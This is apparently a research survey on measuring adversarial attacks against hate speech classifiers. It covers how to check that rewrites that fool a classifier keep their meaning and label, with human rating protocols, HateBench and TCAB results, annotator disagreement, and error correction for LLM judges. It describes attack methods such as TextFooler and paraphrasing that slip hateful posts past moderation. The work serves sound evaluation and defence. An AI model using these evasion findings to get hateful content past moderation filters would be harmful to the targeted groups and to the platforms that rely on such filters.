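An entailment model compares two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so it should catch an added "not". Checking that two texts mean the same thing requires running the model in both directions, because "People from [group] are selfish" follows from "People from [group] are selfish and lazy", but not the other way round.

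An entailment check can be stricter than cosine similarity in ways the tester may not want. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes two methods of toning down emotional texts, with almost equal average cosines of 0.846 and 0.827. The entailment model accepted 95.1% of the texts from the first method but only 27.8% from the second. It labelled most of the rest from the second method as neither entailment nor contradiction, because that method adds explanatory text. It found contradictions in only 1.9% and 3.6% of the texts, respectively, so a tester who rejected only contradictions would keep nearly everything from both methods.

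An entailment model can also fail on unfamiliar texts. The one Frias tried separated faithful rewrites from altered ones with an AUC of 0.831 on one set. On a set from a separate writing session, its AUC was 0.533, close to chance, though the set was so small that the true value could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Roth and colleagues' trained attacker also got many label-changing paraphrases past a contradiction check.

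Language models used as checkers can follow more detailed instructions about what must survive. Much of the evidence on how well they check meaning comes from detoxification, in which a system rewrites a rude text politely and keeps the rest of the message. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checks with native speakers' ratings in nine languages. The full dataset had about 16,600 rewrites from 20 systems. An embedding-based measure agreed with people's ratings of meaning better than any of the six language models tested did in every language except English, Russian and Spanish. Language models did better at rating fluency in most languages.

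That result doesn't show that cosine similarity is good enough for an attack test. The winning measure gave a weight of 0.6 to the rewrite's similarity to a human-written polite version, and an attack test has no such reference text. The language models were from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, and later ones may do better. The rewriting systems were trying to keep the meaning, so the raters probably saw few rewrites that reversed it.

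Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) suspected that ordinary test data of this kind makes similarity measures look better than they are, so they built 500 harder examples for *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. For each source sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another stayed close to the wording but contained an error, such as naming the wrong person at a lunch. Three people rated each example, and their agreement was high (0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Many similarity measures that had seemed reasonable on older data showed no correlation with these ratings. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a check has to account for the change the writer asked for.

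In a hate speech test, the checker needs to know that a rewrite may change the wording but not the target, the claim or the attitude. Otherwise, even people can approve a rewrite that changes one of these. In *AraDetox* (2026), raters judged Arabic posts that GPT and Gemini models had made polite, and found that both kinds of model removed the offence and preserved the intended meaning. That is success for detoxification, but if a tester asked the same question about an attacker model's rewrites, a politely neutralised post could count as faithful. Detoxification success is also usually measured as the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic, which is nearly the same calculation as an ASR.

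Agreement between two automatic checks doesn't prove much, because both can wrongly accept a rewrite that reverses the meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which built a dataset of hate speech posts paired with polite rewrites, used a language model to judge, yes or no, whether the meaning survived, then measured the model's agreement with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.70.

Comparing language models with people is more useful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science studies and found that language models agreed with people more where people agreed more with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators on a given task. However, the first paper covered sorting single texts into categories, not comparing two versions of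 a post. A tester who wants a language model to check meaning should first compare it with people on rewrites from the attack, which are usually harder to judge than average.

### A protocol for rating meaning

The raters should see a random sample of the rewrites that flipped the verdict, including those an automatic check would reject, each paired with its original. If they judge that about half the pairs keep their meaning, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 pairs and about five with 400. Five raters per pair is reasonable. They need to know the slang as well as the language. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, native speakers gave lower scores for meaning than people with limited English, so a cheaper panel with limited English may approve more rewrites. Raters should be adults who have agreed to read hateful material and can stop at any time.

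Raters judge fluency first, before they see the originals. They read texts one at a time, some rewritten and some unaltered, and say whether each seems natural and whether someone has tampered with it. The unaltered texts should not be reused later in paired comparisons. If raters suspect tampering in 21% of real posts, rewrites that they suspect at the same rate are natural enough.

Then the raters see the pairs. The order of the two texts is random, and nobody tells the raters which one is the original, which attack produced the other or what the classifier decided. Highlighting the differences helps them spot a single added word in a long post. The instructions could read:

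> Compare the two texts. Ignore spelling, grammar and style. How far do you agree that they say the same thing about the same people, with the same attitude towards them?

Raters answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the tester decides before the study that a pair passes if most raters choose 4 or 5. A majority is safer than an average, for the reason Herel's scale shows, and it doesn't require raters to choose exactly the same point. In the 2020 study, only about five of the ten workers typically chose the most common answer. Two further questions cover whether the rewrite leaves out anything important and whether it adds anything new. The tester can then report separately how many rewrites kept the whole meaning and how many kept only the attack on the group. Testing whether a rewrite is still hateful when read on its own requires a different question and,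 ideally, different raters.

About one pair in five should be a control with a known answer:

| Type of control | First text | Second text | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | People from [group] are selfish | People from [group] are selfish | Agree |
| Known paraphrase | People from [group] are selfish | People from [group] always put themselves first | Agree |
| Known reversal | People from [group] are selfish | People from [group] are not selfish | Disagree |
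| Changed target | People from [group] are selfish | People from [another group] are selfish | Disagree |

Unaltered pairs identify raters who aren't paying attention, and the tester can drop anyone who keeps failing them, under a rule fixed beforehand. The other controls measure how often careful raters make mistakes. Let a be the share of attack rewrites that pass, t the share of known paraphrases that pass and f the share of known reversals and changed targets that pass. A corrected estimate of the share that really kept the meaning is:

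(a − f) ÷ (t − f)

If 50% of the attack rewrites pass the meaning check, along with 90% of the paraphrases and 20% of the reversals and changed targets, the corrected share is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 43%. With an ASR of 60%, the meaning-adjusted rate would then be about 26% instead of 30%. The correction works only if the controls are about as hard to judge as the real rewrites, so most of them should be subtler than the ones in the table. An example is a post that now quotes the insult in order to reject it.

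The tester can also use the rated pairs to choose a cut-off for an automatic check, or to test a language model as a checker, before using either on the rewrites that nobody has read. The tester should choose the cut-off on one set of pairs and measure its errors on another, preferably from a different attacker model or dataset. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on altered rewrites) was 75% on the texts he had fitted it to, but 53% on the separately written ones.

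## Checking that the label is still correct

A rewrite that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its label too, but hate speech has many exceptions because the label also depends on whom the text attacks. Changing "People from [group] are selfish" to "People from my street are selfish" keeps the insult almost word for word, but the result is no longer hate speech because the residents of a street aren't a protected group. "I wouldn't lend money to anyone from [group]" shares only two words with the original and makes a different accusation, but it should still get the same label.

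Polite rewriting can also remove the hate from a text while preserving its meaning. If the rewriting in *LLM in the Loop* worked, every pair in its dataset passed a check on meaning even though the correct label changed. A tester who wants to know whether a flip in the classifier's output is an error therefore has to ask people about the label directly.

### Relabelling the rewrites

Annotators should read each rewrite as if it were an ordinary post and decide whether it is hateful, without seeing the original text or the classifier's score or decision. Someone who has just read the original knows what the rewrite is supposed to say, and may see an insult that is no longer there. An annotator who knows that the classifier passed the text may be inclined to agree with that decision or to look for reasons to reject it.

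The batch should contain flips, non-flips (rewrites that didn't change the verdict) and some unaltered posts, both hateful and harmless. If every text had started out hateful, annotators would soon come to expect hate. Comparing flips with non-flips shows whether flips lose their labels more often. The unaltered posts show how often these annotators disagree with the gold labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers disagreed with the gold labels in their study on about 11% of unaltered reviews. No annotator should see two versions of the same post.

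The annotators need the definition of hate speech that produced the gold labels, along with any context the original annotators had, such as the post being replied to. With a different definition, some labels would change even if the texts didn't. The questions can be short:

> Read this text on its own. Is it hate speech under the definition above? Answer yes, no or can't tell. If yes, which group does it attack?

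To check whether the rewrite still attacks the same group, the tester compares the answer to the second question with the group recorded for the original post. The annotators don't need to see the original. "Can't tell" is for garbled texts and outputs that aren't posts, such as a fragment of the attacker model's instructions. The tester should decide in advance how to treat these answers and how to combine annotators' conflicting votes. Counting "can't tell" as a lost label is the cautious choice, because nobody has confirmed that the classifier missed anything.

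The tester then calculates the share of flips that kept their label and multiplies it by the ASR:

valid success rate = ASR × share of flips that keep their label

Written out in counts, the number of flips cancels:

(flips ÷ eligible texts) × (valid flips ÷ flips) = valid flips ÷ eligible texts

If 60 of 100 eligible posts flip, and annotators find that 21 of a random sample of 30 flips are still hateful, the valid success rate is about 60% × 70%, or 42%. The sample has to come from the flips alone so that the number of flips cancels when the two rates are multiplied. Using a share calculated from all the rewrites usually makes the result too high.

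### HateBench's success rates after relabelling

Shen and colleagues published both numbers needed for this calculation. They took 30 samples and examined the rewrites that each of five attacks produced against each of three classifiers, 450 in all. Three of the paper's authors judged whether each rewrite was "equivalently hateful", meaning that it targeted the same identity group as the original and was still hateful.

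Each cell in the table gives the ASR, the share judged equivalently hateful, and the product of the two, which the paper doesn't calculate. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI's older moderation model | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.782 × 76.0% = 0.59 | 0.728 × 87.5% = 0.64 | 0.758 × 81.0% = 0.61 |
| TextBugger | 0.849 × 84.6% = 0.72 | 0.833 × 88.5% = 0.74 | 0.783 × 100% = 0.78 |
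| PWWS | 0.933 × 71.4% = 0.67 | 0.903 × 83.3% = 0.75 | 0.883 × 76.9% = 0.68 |
| TextFooler | 0.966 × 73.3% = 0.71 | 0.974 × 92.6% = 0.90 | 0.975 × 85.7% = 0.84 |
| TextFooler, group words protected | 0.852 × 95.4% = 0.81 | 0.955 × 96.2% = 0.92 | 0.952 × 100% = 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.824 × 34.8% = 0.29 | 0.939 × 44.4% = 0.42 | 0.833 × 39.1% = 0.33 |

The paraphrase attack changes rank the most. Against OpenAI's model, it has the second-highest ASR of the five unrestricted attacks but the lowest product. Against Perspective, TextFooler leads on ASR by almost 12 points, but its product is level with TextBugger's.

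The paper doesn't give the denominators of the percentages, but the figures suggest what they are. No whole number out of 30 gives 34.8%, but 8 out of 23 does. Likewise, 39.1% is 9 out of 23, and 92.6% is 25 out of 27. The annotators therefore seem to have calculated each percentage from only the flips among the 30 rewrites, as the formula requires. Multiplying the percentages by the ASR would be wrong if they covered all 30 rewrites.

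#### Why protecting some words makes the attack stronger

In the rewrites that were no longer equivalently hateful, the researchers found that the attacks had mostly altered the words for identity groups. The way these attacks choose words explains this. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, measures how much the classifier's score changes, and starts with the words that change it most. In a separate analysis, Shen and colleagues found that group names were often among the most influential words for all three classifiers. The attack therefore tends to replace the group's name early, and the replacement may refer to a different group or to nobody in particular.

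The researchers then ran TextFooler again and barred it from changing words that refer to identity groups. Its ASR against Perspective dropped from 0.966 to 0.852, but the share of altered texts that were still as hateful as the originals rose from 73.3% to 95.4%. The product of the two rose from 0.71 to 0.81, so the restricted version is the stronger attack despite its lower ASR. The same happened with the other two classifiers, although the gain against OpenAI's model was small.

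Barring the attack from replacing the group's name can help it find rewrites that keep the target, even though an unrestricted attack could make the same edits. The attack stops as soon as the verdict changes, so if replacing the name changes it, the program records a success and stops searching.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. An ASR of 0.852 would require 101.4 flips out of 119 texts, or 102.2 out of 120, so it doesn't fit the set of texts used in the main run against Perspective. The other two classifiers' restricted rates don't fit their main sets either. The restricted attack may have run on different, perhaps fewer, texts. The label shares also come from 30 rewrites or fewer per cell, so the products have wide margins of error. The claim that protecting group words makes more flips valid is better supported, because it held for all three classifiers and follows from how the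 attack works.

#### How close the products are to the valid success rate

The products may be too low for a platform that wants to know how much hate speech gets through, because they exclude rewrites that are still hateful but target a different group. The paper doesn't report the two criteria separately, so readers can't tell how many of the failed rewrites were of this kind.

In another respect the products may be too high. The annotators judged each rewrite against its original, so they could probably recognise a misspelled or oddly replaced word that would have puzzled someone reading the rewrite alone. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.788. This statistic compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement expected by chance:

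alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 0.788 means the three annotators disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance. Alpha was 0.846 when the team labelled the original dataset, so the rewrites may have been somewhat harder to judge, although the two tasks weren't identical. The annotators had all seen the original text, so their agreement doesn't show that a reader who hadn't seen it would reach the same verdict.

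The ASRs also have problems, including the mismatched thresholds for OpenAI's model. Becker and colleagues drew a fresh sample, on which TextFooler's ASR against Perspective was 88% instead of 97%. If the same share of flips had stayed hateful, the product of that share and the ASR would fall from 0.71 to about 0.65.

Automatic similarity scores would not have shown which attacks most often made the original label wrong. PWWS had the highest METEOR score against every classifier, between 0.936 and 0.953, and changed only 10% to 12% of the words. Yet of the four attacks that edit words or characters, it had the smallest share of rewrites that were as hateful as the original, against every classifier. Replacing one word barely lowers METEOR, even if that word names the targeted group.

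A language model could relabel the texts more cheaply, but its errors may not balance out. When Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the original HateBench texts, it labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and only 270 hateful texts as non-hateful. A labeller with that tendency would miss many cases where the hate had disappeared. With the same error rates, it would raise the paraphrase attack's success rate against OpenAI's model from 44.4% to about 51%.

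### Why flips lose their labels more often

A good classifier's output changes more often when a rewrite is no longer hateful than when it still is. Rewrites that are no longer hateful are therefore overrepresented among those that change the output, even when the attacker model usually preserves the label.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* measured this with film reviews. The researchers recruited 43 people online and asked each to fool a classifier on four reviews by replacing single words while preserving the meaning and grammar. After every change, participants saw the classifier's prediction, with the most influential words highlighted. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes for each review. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews.

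A separate group of people then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Each rater saw 30 texts drawn at random from the originals, the flips and the non-flips, and each text had 3.55 raters on average. A text counted as positive if its average rating was above 3 and negative if it was below 3. The last column of the table is the ASR multiplied by the share of flips that kept their sentiment.

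| Attacker | ASR | Flips that kept their sentiment | Non-flips that kept their sentiment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% | 28% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 98% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one text) | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | none | 82% |

People had a higher ASR than BAE or Genetic, but a lower product than either. They kept editing each review until the classifier's label changed, and in 42% of their successes the readers' label changed too. The highlighting may have encouraged this, since the most influential words in a film review often express an opinion.

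A tester should calculate the share of labels that are still correct from the flips alone, because including the non-flips can inflate the result. People produced about 83 flips, of which about 48 kept their sentiment, and 87 non-flips, of which about 78 did. Across all 170 rewrites, about 126, or 74%, kept their sentiment. Multiplying the 48.8% flip rate by 74% gives 36%, but only 28% of the rewrites were flips that kept their sentiment.

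Of the 126 rewrites that kept their sentiment, 48 fooled the classifier, or 38%. This is the classifier's failure rate on valid rewrites. The valid success rate also depends on how often the attacker produces a valid rewrite, so an attacker who often changes the sentiment lowers it even if the classifier is no better. A tester can calculate the classifier's failure rate on valid rewrites only if annotators have also labelled the rewrites that did not fool it.

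Heavier editing probably doesn't explain why flips lost their sentiment more often. Among the rewrites that kept their sentiment, people changed 7.5% of the words in flips and 8.6% in non-flips. Genetic and BAE changed about twice as many words in non-flips as in flips, because they kept editing when earlier changes failed.

The reviews themselves may explain part of the difference. A lukewarm review is easier to flip, and readers are also more likely to disagree about whether it is positive. The researchers reported how far each text's rating moved from that of its original, which helps to separate this effect from changes in sentiment caused by the rewrite. When people wrote the rewrites, ratings moved by an average of 1.15 points in flips and 0.35 in non-flips, so the successful rewrites had altered the sentiment more. For BAE, the average was 0.29 points in both. The reviews that BAE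 flipped may have started closer to the middle of the scale, or a few large reversals may be hidden in the average. A tester should therefore have annotators label the originals of the flips too, with different people reading the two versions.

All these percentages exclude 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. A rewrite that blurs a clear opinion is likely to get that rating, so excluding these texts probably overstates how well the attacks preserve sentiment. The equivalent in a hate speech test would be to drop every rewrite that split the annotators evenly, even though the attacker model has often toned those rewrites down.

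### How often labels survive across attacks

The largest check of this kind covers abusive comments as well as reviews. For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.5 million successful rewrites from twelve attacks on three classifiers. Their six datasets are split evenly between sentiment and abuse. They attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and in the abuse datasets they attacked only toxic texts.

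They randomly sampled successful rewrites from each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, usually 30 per combination. Five workers rated the sentiment or toxicity of each of the 5,581 rewrites from 1 to 5, seeing one rewrite at a time. An abusive comment kept its label if its median rating was above 3, meaning at least three of the five workers chose 4 or 5.

Overall, 67.6% of the rewrites kept their label, with individual attacks ranging from 61.1% to 73.9%. The share varied much more by task than by attack. It was 80.7% to 81.3% on the abuse datasets and 48.3% to 52.4% on the sentiment datasets, so results from film reviews are a poor guide to how often rewritten abusive comments keep their label.

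Sentiment may be easier to reverse than abusiveness because it can depend on a single adjective. In one of the paper's examples, an attack changes "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier labels the result positive, and so would most readers. An abusive comment often contains several insults, and it is still abusive if one of them is left. Readers can also recognise a misspelled insult.

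Even the 81% doesn't apply directly to hate speech, because the workers rated toxicity. If an attack replaces the name of a group but leaves the insult, the comment is still toxic but may no longer be hate speech. Shen and colleagues found that their rewrites failed mainly in this way.

Asthana and colleagues had workers rate only the rewrites that changed the classifier's output, not the original texts or the failed rewrites. For some of the rewrites counted as losing their label, the workers may have disagreed with the dataset's label on the original text too. This could matter most for the climate change tweets, which have a neutral category, because a neutral tweet kept its label only if the median rating was exactly 3.

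The label shares can still change which attack looks stronger. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, TextFooler succeeded 82% of the time and DeepWordBug 79%. But 74% of TextFooler's sampled rewrites were still toxic, compared with 84% of DeepWordBug's:

TextFooler: 0.82 × 0.74 = 61%  
DeepWordBug: 0.79 × 0.84 = 66%

Each of these label shares comes from about 90 rewrites, so chance could explain the reversal. Still, the reversal shows that a three-point lead in ASR means little until someone has checked the labels.

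Relabelling on this scale was not very expensive. The study paid its workers about $3,200, or 57 cents for five ratings of each rewrite, at rates intended to give them at least $15 an hour. At that price, a sample of 400 rewrites would cost about $230. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 1.5 million attacks aren't entirely successful because the true label changed too. They say a version with only human-checked rewrites would be useful but much more expensive to create.

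### What wrong labels do in training

If a developer retrained a classifier on the paraphrases that fooled OpenAI's older model and kept the original labels, up to 56% of those labels would be wrong, judging by the annotators' figures. The true share would be lower if some paraphrases had become hateful towards a different group.

These errors do more damage than random ones because they train the classifier to reverse correct decisions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60 of 100 eligible posts flip and 35 of those rewrites are still hateful. The developer labels all 60 "hateful" and retrains the classifier. If it now flags 20 of the 25 harmless rewrites but still misses all 35 hateful ones, the ASR on the same rewrites falls from 60% to 40%. The classifier looks more robust, but it catches no more hate speech than before and wrongly flags 20 more harmless posts.

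Wrong labels can also enter the data when a model writes new examples instead of editing old ones. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a language model to imitate attacks written by people. For hate speech, the model received the first half of a post and its intended label, then wrote the second half. If the intended label is "hateful" but the model writes a harmless ending, the post can enter the training data mislabelled. Supplying the label greatly reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. A second version, called ICE, used a small classifier to steer each new word towards the intended label.

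The researchers counted incorrect labels in a different task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They read 100 examples from each method and compared the intended labels with their own. They also added each method's examples to the training data of two classifiers, one for this task and one for hate speech, and tested both on a later round of attacks written by people.

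| Examples added to training | Correct labels (inference) | Accuracy on later attacks (inference) | AUC on later attacks (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5% | 0.78 |
| TextFooler | 51% | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 39.1% | 0.77 |
| ICE | 78% | 43.4% | 0.80 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude, to their surprise, that fewer wrong labels don't necessarily make one method's examples more useful than another's, and they call for more investigation. Direct imitation had the most wrong labels but still improved accuracy on the inference task, while TextFooler had fewer wrong labels and reduced accuracy. ICE had the most correct labels and the best results on both tasks, as one would expect if wrong labels do harm.

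The comparison can show only so much because the methods differ in more than their labels. Direct imitation learns the patterns in attacks written by people, whereas TextFooler only replaces words in those attacks, and the advantage of learning the patterns may outweigh many wrong labels. The hate speech differences are also small, at one to two hundredths, which is about the size of the standard errors. To isolate the harm from wrong labels, a developer could train the same classifier twice on the same rewrites, once with the inherited labels and once with labels from annotators who had read the rewrites. The developer would then need to test both versions on ordinary harmless posts as well as new attacks, because wrong "hateful" labels are most likely to show up as false alarms.

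The developer can correct the labels of rewrites that are no longer hateful and use them to train a classifier. The hate speech dataset that Sinha and colleagues used contains many such examples. Its annotators first wrote posts that fooled a classifier, then altered them slightly so that the correct label changed. Training on a hateful post about [group] and a nearly identical harmless one, each correctly labeled, teaches the classifier that the difference between them matters. If both are labeled "hateful", the classifier learns to ignore that difference.

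## Who decides the label: disagreeing annotators and model judges

Correcting the label of a rewrite assumes that it has one correct label. Annotators often disagree about whether a text is hate speech, so the valid success rate depends on whose label is used. Testers with more rewrites than their annotators can read may use a language model to judge the labels, and its mistakes affect the rate too.

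### Why annotators disagree

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that definitions of hate speech vary by country, and that giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. Despite their experience, the moderators of one popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. In a set of about 24,000 tweets, 5% were labeled hateful by a majority of their annotators, but only 1.3% unanimously. Roughly three-quarters of the tweets that were hate speech by majority vote had at least one dissenter.

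Missing context adds to the problem. "We always put ourselves first" may be a joke when a member of [group] writes it to friends, but an insult when an outsider says the same thing about the group. A rewrite from an attacker model has no real author or conversation, so annotators have to imagine both.

Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts that were anti-Black, vulgar or written in African American English. Participants who leaned conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. Participants' race made less difference. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more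 racist than others did.

Like many of an attacker model's rewrites, the anti-Black posts in the first study contained no slurs or swearing, so the choice of annotators may affect the labels of rewrites more than those of blatant originals. The study also found that Perspective's scores for these posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale. If a tester's annotators would also score high on it, they will tend to label a hateful rewrite harmless when Perspective does, and the valid success rate will be too low.

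Gordon and colleagues estimated how far such disagreement limits any classifier. They used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, each rated by 4 to 10 annotators. Some disagreement is only carelessness, so they first looked at about 100,000 cases in which a person rated the same comment again. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If p is the chance that an answer differs from the person's usual one, two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so p is about 17.6%.

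After removing this noise, the researchers tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. Measured against individual annotators' settled opinions, it had a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.494, so when an annotator consistently considers a comment toxic, the majority agrees only about half the time. Recall is low partly because toxic comments are rare, and the lone annotators who call an ordinary comment toxic add up over many such comments. But a real classifier also did much worse against individuals, with its AUC falling from 0.973 to 0.726.

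Even an unaltered post can lose its label when new annotators read it. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a certain post hateful. Five annotators who vote independently will produce a "hateful" majority only 68% of the time, so nearly a third of such posts would lose their label. If each annotator's chance is 90%, fewer than 1% of posts would lose it. An attack can therefore appear to remove hate when annotators disagree about many of the original posts.

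### One set of flips, several success rates

Suppose again that 60 of 100 eligible posts flip. Five annotators read each of the 60 rewrites, and their votes come out like this:

| Annotators who call the rewrite hateful | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rewrites | 12 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The platform also has a published policy that bans any call to deny people a service because of their group, however polite the wording. Some annotators let polite versions pass. A trained reviewer applying the policy finds that 42 of the 60 rewrites break it.

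| Rule | Rewrites that count as hateful | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five annotators agree | 12 | 12% |
| Most annotators agree | 35 | 35% |
| The rewrite breaks the published policy | 42 | 42% |

The ASR is 60% in every case. The tester can also count each rewrite in proportion to its "hateful" votes instead of giving it a single label. The annotators cast 166 "hateful" votes out of 300, or 55.3%, which gives a rate of 33.2%. This is close to the majority figure, but it measures the chance that a random eligible post flips and a random annotator still finds the rewrite hateful.

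The tester has to apply the same agreement rule to originals and rewrites. If four of five annotators called a post hateful before the attack and four of five call its rewrite hateful, the rewrite is as hateful as the original. But if the tester sets gold labels by majority and requires unanimity for rewrites, the label counts as lost. Requiring unanimity for both also changes the denominator. If annotators were unanimous about only 40 of the 100 originals, and all 12 unanimous rewrites came from those, the valid success rate would be 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, instead of 12%.

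A platform that wants to know how often rewording gets around its rules needs the policy figure. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a similar standard for chatbot tests, in which an expert decides whether a response violates the stated policy. They warn that without precise criteria nobody can say how accurate a judge is, especially for contested concepts such as hate speech. Moderators who apply the same policy will still disagree sometimes, but readers can consult the policy to see what the 42% refers to. The unanimous figure is useful as a cautious minimum, since hardly anyone would dispute those 12 errors.

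Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a majority vote overrides the labels of minority groups without anyone having openly decided that it should. They propose that developers choose whose views count, as if selecting a jury. A tester can take the simpler step of reporting separately how members of the targeted group voted. Otherwise, if three outsiders call a rewrite harmless and two members of the group call it hateful, the majority label hides the group members' view.

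### GPT-5-mini as the judge of HateBench

Language models can apply one rule to thousands of texts, but that rule may differ from the one in their instructions. Becker and colleagues checked for this before using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label their new dataset. On the original HateBench texts, the model agreed with the human labels on 6,772 of 7,838 (86.4%).

That overall figure combines two very different error rates. GPT-5-mini caught 91.8% of the hateful texts, but it also labeled 17.8% of the roughly 4,197 harmless ones hateful. Its accuracy and F1 score were almost the same as those published for TweetHate. When a judge makes as many mistakes as the target classifier, its label is only weak evidence of which one is right when they disagree, because either could be wrong.

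Agreement also depended on which model had written the text. The judge disagreed with people on 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5 but on 28.9% of those from OPT, an older Meta model. The researchers then labelled 900 of their newly generated texts themselves, 100 from each of nine models, and the judge matched their labels on 87.6%. It matched every label on texts from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, but those texts were easy to label because the two models had refused more than 80% of the requests and written nothing hateful. The judge disagreed with the researchers on 36% of OPT's texts.

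The judge's F1 score ranged from 0.754 for texts about Asian people to 0.959 for texts about Christians, and was 0.761 for texts about Black people. Part of the gap could come from different proportions of hateful texts rather than from how well the judge understood each group's texts, because F1 depends on both. With GPT-5-mini's overall error rates, F1 would be about 0.79 for a group with 30% hateful texts and 0.90 for a group with 60%. A tester should instead report the two error rates and the number of texts for each group.

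Becker and colleagues also suspect that the judge's labels favoured OpenAI's current moderation model, probably because OpenAI made both the classifier and the judge, GPT-5-mini. TweetHate had the highest F1 score on the original texts with human labels, but OpenAI's model came first on every measure on the new texts with GPT-5-mini's labels. The comparison can't prove their explanation, because the texts changed as well as the labels. They could test it by having people, or a judge from another developer, relabel the new texts.

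In an attack test, this kind of favouritism would make the classifier look more robust than it is. A judge that shares the classifier's biases will tend to label a flipped text as harmless too, so the tester will discard a real error as an invalid flip.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the share of flips that it calls hateful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hateful texts that the judge calls hateful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it calls hateful. If s is the true share of flips that are still hateful, the judge will on average report:

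observed share = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

The first term counts the hateful rewrites that it recognises and the second counts its false alarms. Rearranging gives:

s = (observed share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is the same correction that a tester can make for human raters with the help of control pairs. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and researchers have long used it for medical screening tests. Suppose GPT-5-mini calls 50% of the flips hateful. With its error rates on the original HateBench texts, the corrected share is:

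(0.50 − 0.178) ÷ (0.918 − 0.178) = 43.5%

The raw figure is not always too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates the true share when that share is low and understates it when it is high. The two errors cancel where:

s = FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR)

GPT-5-mini's errors as a judge cancel out when about 68% of the texts it judges are still hateful. It would therefore overstate the valid success rate of an attack that often removes the hate, and understate that of an attack that nearly always preserves it. The ranking of two attacks could survive, but the gap between them would shrink by about a quarter, because it is multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, or 0.74.

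The correction makes the estimate less precise, since the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes the uncertainty from both the judged texts and the human labels:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of flips judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and hateful texts that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. If the judge labels 400 flips and people label 100 texts of each kind, the raw 50% seems to have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but the corrected 43.5% has one of about 9.

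If people labelled a random 200 of the flips and the tester ignored the judge, the margin of error would be about 7 points. So in a test of this size, correcting the judge's verdicts gives a less precise estimate than using the same amount of human work to label flips directly. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of flips, the corrected margin would only fall to about 6.5 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

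The corrected rate also depends on the rule that produced the human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that the tester has already resolved their disagreements. If the labels come from a majority vote, the formula estimates the majority-vote share. To estimate a policy-based rate, the tester needs separate error rates, measured on texts that reviewers have labelled under the policy.

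### Why borrowed error rates fail on flips

Becker and colleagues measured GPT-5-mini's errors on texts that nobody had attacked, but an attacker selects flips because they fool a classifier. Wording that makes a classifier miss hate may also make a language model miss it.

Suppose 100 rewrites are still hateful, the classifier misses 30 of them, and the judge misses 8. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge should miss two or three of the 30 flips. If all 8 of the judge's misses are among the flips, it misses 27% of them. Its TPR is then 92% on all the hateful rewrites but 73% on the flips, which determine the valid success rate.

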